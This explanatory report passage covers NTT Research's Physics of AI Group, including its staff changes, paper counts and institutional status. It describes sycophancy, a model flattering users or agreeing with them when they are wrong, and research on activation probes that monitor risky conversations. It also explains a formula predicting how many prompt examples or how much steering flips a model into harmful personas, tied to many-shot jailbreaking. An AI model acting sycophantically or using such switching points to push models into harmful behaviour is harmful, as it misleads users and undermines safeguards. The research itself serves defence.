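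Explanations of AI are also easier to test on tasks where the right answer is known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons at once. Several popular methods for explaining AI can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. They do not argue for small models in particular, but an experimenter who has designed the task knows what there is to find.

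*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many companies and universities, argues that knowing how models work would help people monitor and control them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, describes, among other gains already made, a method Zeiler and Fergus developed in 2013 to see which parts of an image a network was using. They used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. Such cases show that studying networks can be useful, but not that it will produce laws like Newton's.

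The group has begun to address the worry about small models in the most direct way, by studying large ones as well. Its July 2026 papers include work on how language models organize emotions, how their beliefs change, and how several models can reach a biased consensus when they debate. A stronger test would be to derive a rule from a small model and publish its prediction for a frontier system before testing that system.

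## Staff, output and place within NTT since the launch

At the launch in April 2025, NTT Research named Tanaka, Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana as the core team. They had already written papers together at Harvard. Okawa became a research scientist in the PHI Lab in September 2023, when NTT Research (2023) announced a round of new hires. Lubana, listed as an intern in the lab's 2023 papers, was now a postdoctoral fellow. According to the Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, he received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2024. His research there examined how rules for managing AI risk can fail, for instance when a model suddenly gains a new ability.

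### Changes in the team

NTT Research (2025) announced on 2 October 2025 that the Harvard child psychiatrist Mai Uchida had joined the group. Uchida leads its work on how AI affects users' mental health. Her first projects concern empathy, the delivery of critical feedback, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Showing empathy can conflict with avoiding sycophancy, since a chatbot that comforts a distressed person by agreeing with everything they say may do harm.

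Uchida said that building trustworthy AI "requires a deep understanding of the humans who interact with it". According to the same announcement, the group's long-term plan is to study people and AI as a single system, which goes beyond its launch mission of explaining how models work. Uchida remained an associate professor at Harvard's medical school and continued to run a program on childhood depression at Massachusetts General Hospital, so her NTT role is probably part-time, though NTT did not say so.

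Lubana has since moved to Goodfire, a company that wants people to be able to understand and debug AI "like software". His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Ekdeep Singh*, gives Goodfire as his affiliation but no joining date. He had probably joined by 3 November 2025, because Goodfire lists a paper of that date, with Lubana as first author, among its research.

Lubana's affiliation would have been unclear from the papers alone. In July 2026, NTT Research listed Lubana under Goodfire for one paper and under the PAI Group and the CBS-NTT program for another. Researchers often list the institution where they did the work, even if they have left by the time the paper appears.

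NTT listed Eric Bigelow under the PAI Group in April 2025, but not as part of the core team. One of the July 2026 papers lists Bigelow's affiliations as Goodfire, Harvard's psychology department and NTT Research, while another omits Goodfire. Bigelow has evidently worked with Goodfire, but these lists don't show whether or when Bigelow left NTT.

NTT Research has not published a headcount for the group, and author lists are a poor guide to its size. Its *NTT Scientists Present Breakthrough Research on AI Deep Learning at ICLR 2025* (2025) listed six authors under the group's name, and the July 2026 announcement listed four. Some of the six also belonged to university departments and may have been students or visitors.

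### Counting the papers

NTT announces its papers at the main machine-learning conferences, which gives a rough measure of the group's output.

| Conference | Papers NTT announced | Papers from the group |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, April 2025 | 9 | 5 |
| ICML, July 2025 | 12 | 3 |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 15 | 2 by name, 7 at most |
| ICML, July 2026 | 5 | 3 |

NTT Research (2025) wrote that five of the fifteen NeurIPS papers concerned "focus areas for the PAI Group", though one of the five came from a different NTT laboratory. Of the eight papers associated with NTT Research, two name the PAI Group, one of them jointly with the PHI Lab. Two others name only the partnership with Harvard's CBS, three name NTT Research without a unit, and one belongs to the PHI Lab alone. The group may have contributed to any of the eight except the PHI Lab's own paper.

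The group had three ICML papers in both 2025 and 2026. Its share of NTT's total rose from a quarter to three-fifths because the total was smaller in 2026, when the announcement covered only the PAI Group and one set of laboratories in Japan.

These counts include any paper with at least one co-author from the group. For example, a 2025 paper on tools for interpreting vision models has ten authors, of whom only Lubana was in the core team. Of the eleven papers that NTT credited to the group at ICLR 2025 and the two ICML conferences, Tanaka co-authored nine, Lubana eight and Okawa five. Lubana's move may therefore reduce the group's output noticeably, unless the collaboration continues through Goodfire.

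Several of the papers deal with practical problems in language models. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, presented at ICLR 2025, examined how much a model's answer depends on single tokens, the words or pieces of words it produces one at a time. The researchers made models rewrite their text from different points and found that at some tokens, including punctuation marks, a different choice led to a very different result. Methods that judge a model's uncertainty only from its final answer can miss this.

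At ICML 2025, the group had a paper on knowledge editing, the practice of changing a model's weights to correct a single fact. NTT Research reported that such edits also distort the model's internal representations of other people or things, which damages its recall and reasoning.

One of the NeurIPS papers from the Harvard partnership was about activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The probes could flag risky conversations with about a millionth of the computation that standard monitors need. Researchers from Goodfire, the University of Cambridge and other institutions also worked on the paper.

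### Predicting when a model will change its behaviour

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, one of the three ICML 2026 papers, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tried to write a single formula for two ways of controlling a language model without changing its weights.

- In-context learning means putting examples in the prompt. If a prompt contains many questions with answers in a certain style, the model tends to answer the next question in that style.
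- Activation steering means changing the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers record the average activity on prompts that show some trait, subtract the average on contrasting prompts, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is answering.

The researchers treat both as changes in the model's "belief" that a certain pattern of behaviour is the right one to follow. They use the word in its Bayesian sense, where belief starts from a prior, the probability given to an idea before any evidence, and changes as evidence comes in. A convenient measure of belief is log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an idea is true to the probability that it is false. On this scale, each new piece of evidence is added, and zero means a probability of 50%.

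In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence, while steering shifts the prior. This gives

log odds = b + a·m + γN<sup>1−α</sup>

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The number b is the model's starting inclination, which is negative for behaviour that training has discouraged. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count. Finally, α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones, as previous studies had observed.

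The steering term relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. If so, moving twice as far in that direction should add twice as much to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence from N examples is the square root of N. The formula then gives these probabilities that the model will show the behaviour:

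| Examples in the prompt | Steering against it (m = −1) | No steering (m = 0) | Steering towards it (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Without any examples, steering makes little visible difference, since the model almost never shows the behaviour in any of the three cases. With 36 examples, the same change in steering takes the probability from 12% to 88%. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

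N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

In the example this is 64, 36 or 16, depending on the steering.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. They used five personas that the model would not normally adopt: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not succeed just by always agreeing. They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, varied the steering, and measured the probability the model gave to each answer.

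The results followed the S-shaped curves that the formula predicts. The model's behaviour changed after fewer examples with positive steering and after more with negative steering. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for the switching points N* was 0.97. Results were similar for two other models of similar size, and for a task in which the model had to learn new meanings for the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

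The researchers tested the formula on held-out data, which is more convincing than fitting a curve to data already seen. But the held-out data came from the same personas and models, at steering strengths not used for fitting. They still had to measure a model's behaviour to find a, b, γ and α, so the formula cannot yet predict the switching point for an untested persona or model.

The curves fit average behaviour better than individual answers, and very strong steering breaks the pattern. Steering usually worked in only one or a few of a model's layers, and it had no clear effect in one other small model, Phi-4-mini. The researchers considered only two possibilities at a time, the persona or its absence, and left larger models to future work.

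The most obvious use is in defending against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts giving them too. A developer who tests a model with 10 examples might conclude that it is safe, even if its behavior changes sharply at 40. With a reliable estimate of the switching point, the developer would know how far to test. A numerical estimate is also a better result than a general description for a group that hopes to find laws of AI, because other researchers can check the numbers.

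Seven people wrote the paper, and only Bigelow and Tanaka list NTT Research among their affiliations. Three of the seven, including both lead authors, list Goodfire, which includes the paper among its own research. NTT can reasonably count the paper as the group's, though it is equally Goodfire's work.

### A group or a lab

The group's place in NTT Research has become more formal since April 2025, though the company announced only the launch itself. The closing text of the launch release still referred to three laboratories. Two weeks later, the company's standard description listed "four groups", with the PAI Group alongside the laboratories for physics, cryptography and medicine. By July 2026, the group was one of "four research pillars".

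The ICLR announcement of April 2025 described the group as "formerly known as" the Harvard fellowship program. This can't be right, since the program belonged to Harvard and the group came out of the PHI Lab. However, many of the same people worked under both names.

On 9 May 2026, NTT Research's web page for the group was titled "PAI Group". By 18 August the title was "PAI Lab", with "Laboratories" in the line below, but the rest of the text was almost the same. "Group" appears nearly everywhere in the July release, and "the Lab's research" appears once.

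As of 17 August, NTT Research's *Press Releases* listed no announcement of the group's promotion to a laboratory. A few days later, NTT Research's *Our Stories* still gave Tanaka's title as "Lead Scientist, PAI Group". In July 2026, the leadership page, *About Us*, named the directors of the three older laboratories but did not include Tanaka. The change may therefore be only a new label on the website, or NTT Research may have given the group the same rank as its laboratories without yet updating its other pages.

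NTT Research (2026) announced in April that Yoshihisa Yamamoto was retiring as director of the PHI Lab and that Tetsuomi Sogawa would succeed him on 1 May. Sogawa joined NTT's basic research laboratories in 1991 and became their director in 2013. NTT Research expects him to work more closely with NTT's laboratories elsewhere and turn optical research into practical technology. The announcement doesn't mention any change for the PAI Group, which had left the PHI Lab a year earlier.

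### Other AI work at NTT

The PAI Group accounts for only a small part of NTT's work on AI, and most of the rest is closer to a product.

- NTT's Communication Science Laboratories in Japan supplied the other two papers in the July 2026 announcement. One is about reducing communication delays when many computers train a model together, and the other is about recognising noisy signals such as speech.
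- NTT also builds its own language models, called tsuzumi. It announced tsuzumi 2 on 20 October 2025, and NTT Technical Review (2026) describes it as a light, low-cost Japanese model that businesses can buy. NTT researchers presented tsuzumi at NeurIPS as a model that can run on a single graphics chip.
- NTT DATA, the group's IT services business, set up an AI development unit called AIVista in Silicon Valley in late 2025. A former senior figure at Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia leads it, according to a report in the business magazine Toyo Keizai by 茶山 (2026), in *【潜入】NTTがAIブーム震源地に打ち立てた｢開発拠点｣の全貌*.
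- Several NTT laboratories, including the PHI Lab, are developing optical hardware that could reduce AI's use of energy. The Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch's *持続可能なAIへのカギは「光」、NTTが取り組む光電融合や光量子などR&D の最前線* (2026) covers this research, which includes combining optical and electronic components.
- In robotics, NTT's *ロボットが「動く前に未来を予測」、失敗を回避するフィジカルAI技術を開発* (2026) presents a system for loading and unloading goods such as airport baggage. Before the robot moves, the system compares several possible actions and predicts which might make the load collapse or fall.

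NTT calls the robot system "physical AI", a common term for AI that controls machines in the real world. Such a system might use the laws of physics to predict whether a suitcase will fall, whereas the PAI Group uses the methods of physics to study AI models themselves, which may only produce text. The names are similar, and at least one journalist confused the two at the launch. In *NTT launches physics of AI group and AI inference chip design*, Takahashi (2025) described Nvidia's work on self-driving cars and humanoid robots, then wrote that NTT Research was launching the group "to get on board". The launch release does not mention robots or cars.

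In its announcements about the group's work, NTT Research has not named any NTT product that uses it. The products the company launched between late 2025 and mid-2026 were for data security. They included a suite built on attribute-based encryption, which controls who can decrypt data according to characteristics such as their job, and SaltGrain, the first product from the company's new startup incubator. NTT could be using the group's findings internally, for example to test tsuzumi, but it has not said so. The patent on SynFlow suggests that NTT Research saw some commercial value in the pruning method, but does not show that anyone is using the method.
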